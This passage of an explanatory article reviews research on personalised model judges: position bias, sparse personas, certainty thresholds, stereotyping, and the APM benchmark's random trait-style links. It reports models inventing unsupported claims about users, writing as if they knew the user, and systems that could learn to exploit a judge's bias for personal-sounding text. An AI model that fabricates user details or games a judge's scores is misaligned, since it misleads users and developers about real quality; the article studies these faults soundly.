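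Shuffling matters because judges are sensitive to position. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), a personalised judge favoured the answer shown first by 0.24 to 0.48 in log-odds, so the first of two evenly matched answers would win 56% to 62% of the time. When each comparison was posed in four ways, swapping the order and the labels, all four verdicts agreed in only 54% to 55% of cases. Shuffling cancels the average bias towards the first answer, but individual verdicts remain unstable.

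Developers use personalised judges mainly where no recorded choice exists, for example to find out whether users would prefer a new system's answers to generic ones. Suppose users would prefer the new answers in a share w of comparisons, and the judge is right with probability q, whichever answer is the better one for the user. The judge will then report a win rate of

qw + (1 − q)(1 − w)

If w is 60% and q is 63.5%, the reported win rate is 52.7%, which makes a real improvement look negligible. More comparisons would make that figure more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 60%. If the judge's errors favour one kind of answer, the reported rate can be too high or too low.

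### Agreement with people on four datasets

Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4o (the May 2024 version, which they call "GPT-4"), GPT-3.5, Cohere's Command R+ and Meta's Llama 3 70B.

| Dataset | What the judge had to identify | GPT-4's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Which of two replies the described person wrote | 94.6% |
| PRISM | Which of two AI answers the person rated higher | 72.8% |
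| OpinionQA | Which of two survey options the person chose | 63.5% |
| Empathetic Conversations | Which of two essays about a news article the person wrote | 59.1% |

GPT-4 averaged 72.5%, compared with 71.0% for Command R+, 70.2% for Llama 3 and 63.8% for GPT-3.5. All are below the 80% agreement that had made model judges popular for general tasks. The averages also depend heavily on Personal Reddit. Without it, GPT-4's average falls to 65.1%.

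Judging replies from the Personal Reddit dataset is close to a reading comprehension task. The dataset's creators built it to test whether models could infer personal details from what someone writes. For example, *Twin Peaks* aired in 1990 and 1991, so someone who mentions watching it after school is probably in their late forties. A judge given a persona that includes the person's age only has to check which text fits that age. No two people in the dataset had answered the same question, so Dong and colleagues paired each reply with a similar person's reply to a different question. They acknowledge that the task may not be genuine personalisation, and liken it to checking whether one statement follows from another.

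Empathetic Conversations has the opposite problem. Its news articles are mostly distressing, and people respond to distressing news in similar ways, so knowing a writer's traits is little help in identifying their essay. Neither dataset records preferences, and OpinionQA records opinions. Developers use personalised judges to predict which answer a person would prefer, and only PRISM tests this.

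Even on PRISM, most of the agreement did not depend on information about the user. Agreement was 72.8% when the judge was given nine facts about the user and 68.5%, still 18.5 points above chance, when it was given none. Many PRISM pairs contain one answer that most people would consider better, and a judge can pick it without personalising anything. Withholding the persona lowered agreement more on OpinionQA, from 63.5% to 57.5%, and on Empathetic Conversations, from 59.1% to 49.8%. The paper attributes all these figures to Command R+, but those with a persona are identical to GPT-4's in its main results.

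### Persona sparsity

Dong and colleagues blame much of the low agreement on what they call persona sparsity, which is when a persona lacks the facts needed to predict the preference in question. Even a long persona can lack those facts. In their example, knowing that someone is a doctor may help to predict how that person would like an answer about medication, but it is little help in predicting what they like to drink.

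Sparse personas limit how accurate even a perfect judge can be. Suppose that 63% of the people who share a persona choose option A. A judge that has only the persona can't tell these people apart, so it does best by predicting A for all of them, which is right 63% of the time. More generally, if P is the share of people with a given persona who choose A, the maximum accuracy for that persona is the larger of P and 1 − P. A more capable model may get closer to this maximum, but raising it requires more information about the person.

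To test this explanation, the researchers removed facts from the personas. On OpinionQA, GPT-4 agreed with people in 63.4% of 3,015 cases when given the full persona, which included political party and ideology. With only education, location and ethnicity, it agreed in 61.2%, and with religion alone, in 58.8%, about a point more than with no persona. Extra facts helped only a little, so demographic facts of this kind seem to include little of what determines a person's opinion. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites earlier work with similar findings, in which demographic cues rarely improved a model's match with human annotators and differences between individuals were often larger than those between groups.

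The PRISM results are harder to interpret. In the first version of the paper, agreement was 72.7% whether GPT-4 was given only the user's religion or all nine facts. Dong and colleagues attribute this to large differences in quality between the paired answers. In the published version, they tested location, ethnicity and education one at a time instead, and agreement fell to around 60%. They don't explain why a judge given one fact should do worse than a judge given none.

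Disagreement can also have causes other than missing facts. Some of the recorded choices are noisy, and a judge may fail to use a relevant fact available to it.

### Asking the judge how certain it is

If the problem is that some personas contain too little information, a judge might be able to identify those cases itself. Dong and colleagues asked each model to rate its certainty from 1 to 100. The prompt said that a score of up to 20 meant the decision was based on weak or indirect hints, and a score above 80 meant it was based on direct and explicit evidence in the profile. These scores aren't probabilities, because a score of 50 meant "clear and convincing evidence", whereas a probability of 50% would mean the judge had no idea.

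For GPT-4, higher certainty went with higher agreement. On PRISM, agreement rose from 64% in the lowest band of certainty scores to 94% in the highest. The researchers then set a threshold of 80 and analysed the cases on either side separately. Coverage is the share of all cases that pass the threshold.

| Dataset | Cases that passed | Coverage | Agreement when certain | Agreement otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
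| Personal Reddit | 243 of 523 | 46% | 94.2% | 95.0% |
| PRISM | 120 of 991 | 12% | 90.8% | 70.3% |
| OpinionQA | 480 of 3,015 | 16% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| Empathetic Conversations | 4 of 506 | 1% | 100% | 58.8% |

On PRISM and OpinionQA, the threshold raised agreement to the level people expect of model judges. It did so by discarding 88% of the PRISM cases and 84% of the OpinionQA cases. To get 1,000 usable verdicts, a developer would need about 8,300 comparisons like those in PRISM, or about 6,300 like those in OpinionQA.

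The bigger worry is which cases the confidence threshold keeps. For example, 80 of 100 older, churchgoing conservatives might choose option A on a survey question, while 100 people with mixed politics split evenly. A good judge will be certain about the conservatives and uncertain about the others. The threshold removes everyone in the mixed group, and the judge agrees with 80% of the people who remain. But it is wrong about all 20 conservatives who chose B, because their personas look the same as those of the other 80.

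The threshold therefore selects personas for which a stereotype is usually right, rather than people the judge can assess as individuals. A system that gave all users the typical answer for their group would score 80% on this filtered sample without personalising anything beyond the group. The people for whom personalisation matters most are either missing from the sample or counted wrongly within it. Dong and colleagues did not compare the people who passed the threshold with those who didn't, so we don't know how far this happened in their data.

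On PRISM, GPT-4's certainty may also have reflected the answers more than the user. With religion as the only fact in the persona, its certainty still passed the threshold in 92 cases, and it was right in 88% of them. One religious affiliation can hardly be direct and explicit evidence about that many ratings. More likely, one answer was plainly better. No PRISM case passed in the published version's tests with other single facts, so this result too may depend on the fact chosen.

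A certainty threshold that works for one model can be useless for another. On OpinionQA, GPT-3.5 passed the threshold in 97% of cases and was right slightly less often when certain (56.8%) than when not (57.8%). Command R+ passed it in two of 3,015 cases. Dong and colleagues also let the judges declare a tie, but the judges rarely did.

Overconfidence persists in much newer models. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna a legal task in which some questions had no correct option and the model could decline to choose. It still chose an option on 60% of those questions, with an average stated confidence of 0.91 out of 1. A confidence threshold of 0.90 removed many of the errors, but the researchers note that setting such a threshold requires data with known answers. For a personalised judge, that means collecting real users' choices, which the judge was supposed to make unnecessary.

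Another way to measure certainty is to collect several verdicts and count how many agree. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) did this for a judge that forecast which of two designs would win an experiment. The judge's agreement with the real results, corrected for chance, was 0.14 over all cases and 0.29 over the 49% where its votes were least divided. Requiring unanimous votes left only 25% of cases and didn't improve agreement, so a stricter threshold doesn't always lead to better verdicts. These forecasts concerned the behaviour of crowds rather than individual users.

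Certainty scores can still be useful for setting aside cases where the persona obviously doesn't help. A study that uses them should report coverage as well as agreement, and check how the excluded users differ from the rest.

### Compared with human strangers

Before using language models as judges, researchers often hired crowdworkers to read a persona and say what that person would prefer. Dong and colleagues compared the two methods on 300 OpinionQA cases. Thirty Americans recruited through Prolific received the same instructions as GPT-4, and three of them judged each case. Their majority vote was right in 190 cases (63.3%), and GPT-4 was right in 187 (62.3%). Individual crowdworkers' judgements were right 59.6% of the time.

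Dong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 matched people overall and surpassed them on cases of high certainty. The evidence for the second claim is weak. GPT-4 was right in 38 of the 48 cases where it was certain (79.2%), and people were right in 30 of the 42 cases where they were certain (71.4%). Samples this small could easily produce such a gap by chance, and the two sets may contain different cases.

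The overall result is good evidence that a model can replace crowdworkers in this job. It also fits the idea of persona sparsity, since the model and the crowdworkers had the same facts and both matched the real answers of the people described about 63% of the time. But that is too low for either to speak reliably for those people. Two crowdworkers also gave the same answer to a case only about 60% of the time. The paper calls this reasonably high, but two people answering at random would agree 50% of the time.

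This affects how to read later studies that validate a personalised judge against outside raters. Suppose the persona describes a retired farmer, and both the judge and the raters predict that he opposes stricter environmental rules. If he actually supports them, the judge and the raters agree perfectly but are all wrong. High agreement shows that the judge's predictions match how other people interpret the persona, but checking whether that interpretation is right requires the farmer's own answer.

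Research on emotions has found the same gap between outsiders and the person concerned. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the emotion labels that writers gave their own texts with labels from other people and from language models. Both groups of outsiders often failed to reproduce the writers' labels. The models did better than the people in nearly every comparison, but they were still a poor substitute for asking the writer. Telling the models the writer's demographics improved their labels only marginally.

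### Newer models and richer histories

Two research groups have since repeated the PRISM test with newer models. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) reused Dong and colleagues' prompt but made the test harder. It kept only questions that seemed to leave room for personal taste, and only pairs of answers on which five model judges disagreed. This removed most of the pairs in which one answer is better for everyone, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier 72.8%. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the same pairs and also tested OpenAI's o3 on a separate 15% sample of PRISM.

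| Judge and test | No user information | Demographics | Richer information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, contested pairs (Ryan and colleagues) | 54.4% | 53.9% | 57.8% (past choices) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, contested pairs (Zhang and colleagues) | 54.0% | 54.2% | 57.1% (past choices) |
| o3, 15% sample (Zhang and colleagues) | 62.4% | 63.3% | 66.2% (inferred persona and stated wishes) |

Demographics added less than one point in each of these tests, which is less than they added in the original study. Past choices added about three points. The richer information added 3.8 points for o3. It combined a persona inferred from the user's history, the user's own description of how an AI should behave, and the user's ratings of how much qualities such as factuality and creativity matter. Results for other 2025 models changed little. On the contested pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 56.5% without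 user information to 57.8% with Ryan and colleagues' method.

That method has a model guess why the user preferred each chosen answer, since past choices often come without reasons. The system keeps the guesses that help predict the user's other choices, writes a persona based on them, and selects the most informative past choices to go with it. To check the personas, Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each one strongly matched what a PRISM participant had said they wanted from an AI. With the largest model, the personas matched the right participant 56% of the time and a randomly chosen one 46% to 47% of the time, which suggests that much of their content would have suited almost anyone.

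A reward model trained on PRISM participants' pooled choices, without any information about individual users, reached 63.5% accuracy on the contested pairs, beating every judge that Ryan and colleagues personalised through the prompt. Learning what PRISM participants generally like helped more than showing an untrained judge a few of one person's choices. Zhang and colleagues did better by training a judge specifically to infer a user's criteria from past choices. Their judge reached 65.3%, and 68.1% when it also combined many scoring attempts and drew on similar users, but it still got almost a third of the choices wrong.

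A person's past choices may be more useful to a judge model when they come with the person's reasons. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained annotators choose between pairs of chatbot replies, with a neutral option, and then explain their decisions aloud while watching a replay. When a judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet received eight of an annotator's past decisions with the reasons, its agreement with that annotator rose from 48.2% to 58.1% on which reply was less harmful, and from 50.0% to 55.8% on which was more helpful. Random guessing among the three options would score 33%. Adding logs of the annotators' clicks and reading times often made the predictions worse.

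Some of the improvement came from using the annotator's own examples. Averaged over all the settings He and colleagues tried, the judges scored 2.8 points higher on harmlessness and 4.4 points higher on helpfulness with those examples than with another annotator's. But the judges did not significantly beat a rule that always predicted the annotator's most frequent label. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the judges were right only 36% to 37% of the time, barely more often than random guessing would be. Annotators who often differed from the others were also harder to predict in general. This supports the suspicion that the cases a judge gets right come disproportionately from typical people.

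Much longer histories help more, at least for survey answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a study in which models predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. The researchers divided each model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Models scored 0.74 with demographics alone and 0.83 with interview transcripts. In another project, Twin-2K-500, models had about 500 earlier answers from each person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that they were 71.7% accurate, or 87.7% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers, which implies that people did so about 82% of the time.

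It is less clear whether a person's history can be condensed into a persona without losing important information. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) reports that summarising the interviews barely reduced accuracy, but summaries of the Twin-2K-500 answers did worse than the full record. Survey answers are also easier to predict than preferences between AI answers, which depend on wording, length and tone as well as the person's views.

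Giving a model judge a detailed record of the user doesn't guarantee good judgments either. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) studied real users of a personalised research tool. Four model judges had access to the same papers, actions and highlighted passages as each user, plus six worked examples. Their predictions of whether users would be satisfied were no better than those of a rule that always gave the more common verdict.

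## Judges that reward the appearance of personalisation

A personalised judge can have all the facts it needs and still give a high score for the wrong reason. Suppose Marta asks which handrails to buy for her mother's bathroom. A model that knows nothing about her begins its answer with "Knowing how much your family means to you", then gives the advice anyone else would get. A judge with Marta's profile may score this above a plain answer because it sounds as if the model wrote it for her. The judge may also score an answer highly only because it is well written. This problem is separate from persona sparsity, and giving the judge more facts about Marta would not necessarily correct it.

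### Pretending to know the user

In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) used 100 prompts to test whether judges reward the appearance of personalisation. Qwen3.5-27B answered each prompt three times: with no special instruction, with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well, and with an instruction to be warm. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, also answered the prompts. Neither model received any information about a user. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then scored the answers for general quality and, in three separate tests, for personalisation. It was given no description of the user in one test, a random set of traits in another and a written persona in the third.

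| Answers | General quality | Personalisation: no description | Personalisation: random traits | Personalisation: written persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, no instruction | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| Larger model, pretending to know the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Larger model, warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |
| Smaller model, no instruction | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |

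The larger model scored higher than the smaller one on every measure of personalisation, although neither had any information about the user. Scoring the larger model higher isn't always a mistake, because most users would prefer the better answer. But a developer would be wrong to treat the difference as evidence that the model adapted to the user.

Better quality can't explain the effect of pretending, because general quality fell by 1.6 points. When the judge had no description of the user, the personalisation score rose by 369%. This is the least surprising result, since such a judge can do little more than check whether an answer sounds personal. With a written persona, the score more than doubled, but it rose by less than one point and stayed at the bottom of the scale. (Spohn and colleagues don't explain how the average could be 0.81 on a scale that supposedly ran from 1 to 10.) With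 random traits, warmth raised the score slightly more than pretending did. So the fault is real, but its size depends heavily on what the judge receives, and the test used only one judge.

Models also produce text of this kind without being told to pretend. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about a person and six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present or describing the person's flat. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the person lacked adequate support in the three facts. Most of the unsupported claims were inventions, and the rest were stereotypes. Some tasks were hard to do without inventing details, since facts such as a job and two hobbies don't reveal what someone's flat looks like. But even in the most concrete tasks, about 27% of claims were unsupported. A developer who selected answers with a judge that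 favours personal-sounding text could therefore select for these inventions.

Judges differ in how much they reward explicit mentions of facts about the user. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared ratings of answers that contained such mentions, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", with ratings of answers that did not. Human annotators' ratings differed by only 0.03 on average on a five-point scale. Several open-weight judges clearly favoured the answers with explicit mentions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 lower. Models that made such mentions more often in their own answers also tended to reward them more as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though across only five models.

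Showing a judge the user's own writing doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge examples of a user's past writing and had it score new texts without revealing who wrote them. The judge did reasonably well on Amazon reviews, but on Reddit posts it scored some generic model output above what the user had written. On news headlines, its scores hardly separated personalised from generic text.

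### The stereotype shortcut

A model can also appear to personalise a reply by guessing what the user wants from the groups they belong to. If it writes Marta a gentle, sympathetic reply because she is a nurse, a judge that relies on the same stereotype will score the reply as a good fit, even though she wants bluntness.

*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) describes how models infer a user's gender or race from stereotypical topics of conversation. All three models it tested sometimes assumed a gender different from the one the user had stated. In *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI models infer simulated users' preferences from long chat histories. Accuracy was 48.9% for preferences that fitted a stereotype of the user, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for preferences that went against a stereotype. Those models are now old, but the order of the results suggests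 that the models relied partly on stereotypes about the user.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same tendency in predictions of 1,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey. Adding a demographic profile improved accuracy for five of seven models. With GPT-5.1, the average correlation with a person's answers rose from 0.584 to 0.613. But for 81% of people, the model's answers were closer to the centre of their demographic group than their own answers were. Another group member's answers would be closer only about half the time.

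Zhong and colleagues treat the excess over 50% as stereotyping. This is partly unfair, because the best forecast from a demographic profile alone is the group's typical answers, which would score close to 100%. Their stronger evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B. The profile made this model less accurate, yet its answers were still closer to the group's centre for 69% of people. When the models received simulated conversations instead of profiles, GPT-5.1's figure fell from 81% to 32%. It stereotyped less but didn't understand the person better, since its correlation also fell to 0.539 or 0.574, depending on the topic of the conversations, which is below what it achieved with no information.

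These studies tested models on predicting or answering, not on judging. But a judge is the same kind of model, and in many evaluations it is the only check on whether an answer relies on a stereotype.

### Random links between traits and styles

Spohn and colleagues built the Arbitrary Preference Mapping benchmark, or APM, so that neither shortcut would improve scores on average. Each simulated user has traits that show in their writing, such as enthusiasm, anxiety or verbosity. Each answer has styles, such as persuasive, casual or gentle. The benchmark links traits to preferred styles at random in each run, so enthusiastic users who want persuasive answers in one run may want answers that avoid persuasion in another.

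Write a_i for trait i, which is +1 if the user shows the trait, −1 if the user shows its opposite and 0 if it plays no part. C_ji is the link between trait i and style j, and J_j(y) is the judge's score for how strongly answer y shows style j. The reward adds up all the combinations:

r(y) = Σ_j Σ_i C_ji · a_i · J_j(y)

The main theorem states that a model that ignores the user's history has an expected reward of exactly zero, whatever the judge's bias. It needs two assumptions:

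1. Every link averages zero, so E[C_ji] = 0. Giving each link a random sign, with plus and minus equally likely, achieves this.
2. The links are independent of the user's traits, the prompt and the answer.

The second assumption lets each term in the expected reward split into two factors:

E[C_ji · a_i · J_j(y)] = E[C_ji] · E[a_i · J_j(y)] = 0 · E[a_i · J_j(y)] = 0

All of the judge's bias is in the factor that gets multiplied by zero. The sum of the terms is therefore zero as well.

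An example with one trait and one style shows what this rules out. An enthusiastic user (a = 1) wants persuasive answers if the link between the trait and the style is +1, and unpersuasive answers if it is −1. The scores below are invented.

| Model's behaviour | Judge's score for persuasiveness | Reward if link is +1 | Reward if link is −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic answer | 7 | +7 | −7 | 0 |
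| Same answer, judge adds 2 to everything | 9 | +9 | −9 | 0 |
| Always persuasive for enthusiastic users | 8 | +8 | −8 | 0 |
| Has learned the link and follows it | 8 or 3 | +8 | −3 | 2.5 |

The third row goes slightly beyond the theorem as stated, because that model uses information about the user. The proof still holds because the model had no information about the link when it chose its answer, so guessing from stereotypes gains nothing either.

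Spohn and colleagues also prove that an unpersonalised model wins exactly half of its comparisons with another unpersonalised model, if ties count as half a win. This requires a user's preferences and their exact opposites to be equally likely, which is stricter than requiring an average of zero. A link that was +3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise would average zero, but the more persuasive of two answers would win only 25% of comparisons. Random signs meet the stricter condition too.

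They applied the same idea to the four sets of answers from their first test. They scored each answer on ten styles and, with probability one half, replaced each score s with 11 − s. The averages ranged from 5.40 to 5.52, close to the expected 5.5, and the advantage from pretending disappeared. Any judge would have produced averages near 5.5, even one that scored at random, so this check confirms that the bias cancels but is no evidence that the judge can recognise a style.

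### Routing, retrieval and prompt optimisation

The main experiment used ten traits and ten styles, with one active trait per user. Each method could learn from the scores of 4,000 simulated users before a test on 1,000 new ones. The only information about a new user was two earlier prompts, which gpt-oss-120b had rewritten to show the user's trait. Spohn and colleagues compared three approaches:

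- Routing trains a small classifier to read the earlier prompts and predict one style that the user wants or wants to avoid. The system then adds an instruction such as "be persuasive".
- Retrieval finds the three most similar training users and puts either examples or summaries of their preferences in the prompt.
- Prompt optimisation turns the user's history into a block of learned numbers in front of the prompt, much as P-DPO does, and trains the model to use it.

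The table shows the ratio of wins to losses for each method's answers against the unpersonalised ones. The last row is for a version of routing that received the user's true preference instead of predicting it.

| Method | Wins per loss, Llama-3.1-8B | Wins per loss, Qwen-3.5-27B | Average score gain, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 1.01 | 1.04 | +0.02 |
| Retrieval, examples | 0.99 | 1.17 | +0.22 |
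| Retrieval, summaries | 0.98 | 1.16 | +0.26 |
| Prompt optimisation | 1.00 | not tested | not tested |
| Routing | 1.40 | 1.79 | +1.11 |
| Routing, true preference supplied | 1.64 | 2.88 | +1.93 |

As the theorem predicts, the unpersonalised models won about as often as they lost. Routing was clearly the best of the three methods. With Qwen, it won about 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties, while retrieval won about 54%. Even when given the user's true preference, routing won only about 74%, because short factual answers can't vary much in style and a generic answer sometimes suits the user by chance.

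Most of the remaining difficulty was in learning about the user from their earlier prompts. With four earlier prompts instead of two, routing rose to 2.21 wins per loss, and with one it fell to 1.52. Routing also needed a lot of training data, and with 500 training users instead of 4,000 it had only 1.23 wins per loss.

Routing also had side effects. Qwen's accuracy fell from 81% to about 71% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and from 93% to 79% on the age section of a social bias test. Spohn and colleagues call the losses generally small, but a 14-point drop on a bias test seems large for a change of style. Supplying the true preference still lowered accuracy by 8 points, so wrong guesses about the user were not the only cause.

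### What a good score on the benchmark is worth

A score reliably above zero is good evidence that a system has learned something about its users from feedback. Most other tests of personalisation don't provide good evidence of this, because a system can usually raise its score on them by writing better or being more flattering.

But random links also remove real information. People who write tersely may well prefer terse replies, and a model that used this pattern would gain nothing on average. In about half the runs that link anxiety to gentleness, the benchmark rewards a model for not being gentle with anxious users. A system could therefore score well by behaving in ways that would serve real people badly, while a sensible assistant that had received no feedback would score zero.

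The benchmark also covers only style. A system could learn that Marta wants blunt answers and still tell her to give up her job. In principle, researchers could randomise users' value priorities in the same way and have a judge score how strongly each answer expresses each value. That might cancel some biases, such as judges' suspected tendency to mark down self-interested values. But the resulting users would be artificial, because real priorities are not random. Most people rate caring for those close to them highly, so a generic answer that reflects this will fit many real users.

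Finally, the theorem protects only against false success. Once a system has learned the links, its reward depends on whether the judge can tell the styles apart. In the worked case, a judge that scored every answer 7 for persuasiveness would give even a perfect system an average reward of zero. A judge that mistook exclamation marks for persuasion would reward them, and a system trained on its scores might learn to add them.

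Spohn and colleagues chose their judge partly by having candidates score the same answers twice, once for following a style and once for avoiding it. A good judge's two scores should add up to about 11, with one falling as the other rises. This tests whether a judge is consistent, but a consistent judge could still misread a style every time. No people rated the answers, and gpt-oss-120b both wrote the users' prompts and judged the results.

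### Scoring one criterion at a time

APM scores each style separately, and other researchers use narrow criteria without the random links. The reasoning, set out in *Prosa* (2026), is that a single overall score makes the judge combine many considerations, whereas a narrow question needs a decision about only one of them. *PrefDisco* (2025) adapts the criteria to each user. For someone who prefers simple language, a response in plain terms throughout scores 5 and one full of jargon scores 1. A warm opening sentence should affect that score less than it would affect an overall score for personalisation.

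Judges do well when the criteria are concrete. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of assistants that operate a user's phone, a judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of individual criteria. On *Personalized RewardBench*, where the rubric makes the two answers in each pair easy to tell apart, a judge given the rubric chose the same answer as people in 97.5% of cases. It still scored the bad answers too high, giving them an average of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people gave them 0.12.

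Style is harder to score, which matters for a benchmark based on styles. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports that a judge and three annotators agreed least on subjective questions of style, where the annotators also disagreed with one another. Rewording the criteria may not help, because *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying them made model judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

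Someone also has to choose the right criteria for each user. Qiu and colleagues had models write yes-or-no criteria from a user's past texts, then checked how often new texts met all of them. When an untrained 8-billion-parameter model wrote the criteria, 93.1% of users' own Amazon reviews met all of them, but so did 93.0% of the best imitations. For headlines, the imitations passed more often than the users' own.

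Training the model to write criteria that separate users from imitators widened the gap in their pass rates, to between 2 and 8 percentage points in one version. On Reddit posts, that version's criteria passed 85% of users' own texts, 77% of the best imitations and 22% of generic answers, so they caught most generic answers but missed most of the best imitations. The criteria also test how well a text imitates the user's writing, not whether the user would want to read it.

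### Order, length and panels of judges

Some general biases of model judges can look like personalisation, such as a tendency to pick the answer shown first. Stronger judges have less of this bias, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that one of the better judges still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. Judges also tend to favour padded answers, and repeating facts about the user is a form of padding.

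*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) describes a comparison of generic and personalised answers that were similar in length and presented in random order. These steps are worthwhile, but an answer that sounds personal keeps its advantage whatever its position or length. Matching lengths can also hide real personalisation when the user wants shorter answers.

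Judges from different companies might seem to offer better protection, particularly as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four model families it tested favoured their own family's answers. But judges from different families make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

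9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that a panel of 32 judges supplied only about two effective votes. The result was also about two on a task of choosing the better of two answers. Across the three main datasets, the panel did no better than its best single member, to within a fraction of a point. Replacing one or two strong but redundant members with weaker, more distinctive ones made the panels more diverse and slightly more accurate.

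None of these panels judged personalisation, but the same limit should apply. If every judge scores personal-sounding answers a point too high, the panel's average will be a point too high as well. A panel that combined Claude Sonnet 4.6, which marks down explicit mentions of the user, with open-weight judges that reward them might score answers roughly correctly, but only because their biases happened to cancel out.

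A more direct check is to have the same judge score each answer twice, once with the user's profile and once with a stranger's. Suppose an answer that only sounds personalised to Marta gets 6 with her profile and 6 with Jonas's, while one that really suits her gets 8 and 6. Subtracting the second score from the first removes any bonus for good writing or a personal tone, provided the bonus is the same with both profiles. Unlike APM, this check works with real profiles and real values. But it wouldn't catch a judge that relies on stereotypes. If the judge associates nurses with gentle answers, a gentle answer will score higher with Marta's profile than with the profile of someone in another job, whether or not it suits her.

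## Model judges compared with people

An assistant can misuse what it knows about a user by stereotyping them, relying on an outdated fact, carrying over a requirement from an unrelated task, or treating a passing remark as a firm rule. Developers often use model judges to catch these mistakes, assuming that a judge with the user's history can tell whether the assistant used it well.

### Too little and too much

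Suppose a user looking for a degree course insists on studying entirely online because their working hours are unpredictable. Later they mention that their shifts have become regular and a hybrid course, with some teaching in person, would now be fine. They then ask which courses to consider.

Under-personalisation means giving too little weight to user information that applies, as when an answer lists well-known courses but ignores the user's working hours. Over-personalisation means using information that does not apply, or giving information too much weight, as when an answer rules out a good course because the user once complained about a hotel. An answer that still recommends only online courses makes both mistakes, because it follows a requirement the user has dropped and neglects the preference that replaced it.

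*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the two errors at opposite ends of a scale of personalisation strength. The online-only answer doesn't fit on that scale, because stronger or weaker personalisation would not correct it.

In *PERSEVALBENCH*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) built 403 scenarios, including this one, to test whether model judges recognise these errors. For each relevant thing the user says, they decided in advance whether the final answer should ignore it, take it into account or treat it as binding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote a conversation for each scenario, about 27 turns long on average, and two answers to the user's last request. One answer used the history correctly, while the other contained one planted error but was otherwise similar in accuracy, detail and style. A judge read the conversation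 and one answer, then labelled the answer right, under-personalised or over-personalised.

Two graduate students did the same task for 100 of the scenarios. The table shows how many errors of each kind they and the models recognised. If an answer contained both kinds of error, either label counted as correct.

| Judge | Under-personalised (36) | Over-personalised (40) | Both mistakes (24) | Right answers marked wrong (100) |
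|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, average of two | 94.4% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 54.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 1.0% |

Each student recognised 34 of the 36 under-personalised answers, while the best reported judge, Kimi K2.5, recognised 23. The sample is small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Kimi K2.5 also marked a quarter of the right answers wrong, and recognition rates mean little without this figure. Across all 403 errors, a judge that called every answer over-personalised would have scored 67.7%, higher than all four models in the table. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 but left its separate results out of the published version, so the table may understate what stronger models can do.

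People did better than the models in some respects, but two of the models recognised more of the over-personalised answers than the students did. In one of these answers, the assistant helps a user choose a restaurant for their parents' anniversary and compares the choice to the user's rule of never paying to see tribute bands. The comparison is irrelevant, but a reader could easily notice it and think it harmless.

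### Judges that name the opposite error

In 26.6% of their judgements on under-personalised answers, the judges called the answer over-personalised. A developer who acted on these verdicts would make the assistant use less of the user's history when it was already using too little.

Some of the answers contained a second, unplanned error, but the figure was still 21.1% after Liu and colleagues excluded those answers. They also read the judges' explanations for all 173 reversed verdicts. In every case, the judge cited something the user had really said but misjudged whether it applied, what it applied to, or how strongly it applied.

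When the researchers highlighted the relevant passages, the four reported judges recognised only 1.5 to 4 percentage points more errors. But the judges did depend on those passages. In a test on 50 scenarios, removing the passages raised the share of right answers that the judges marked wrong from 12% to 68%, while removing the same number of unrelated turns raised it only to 14%.

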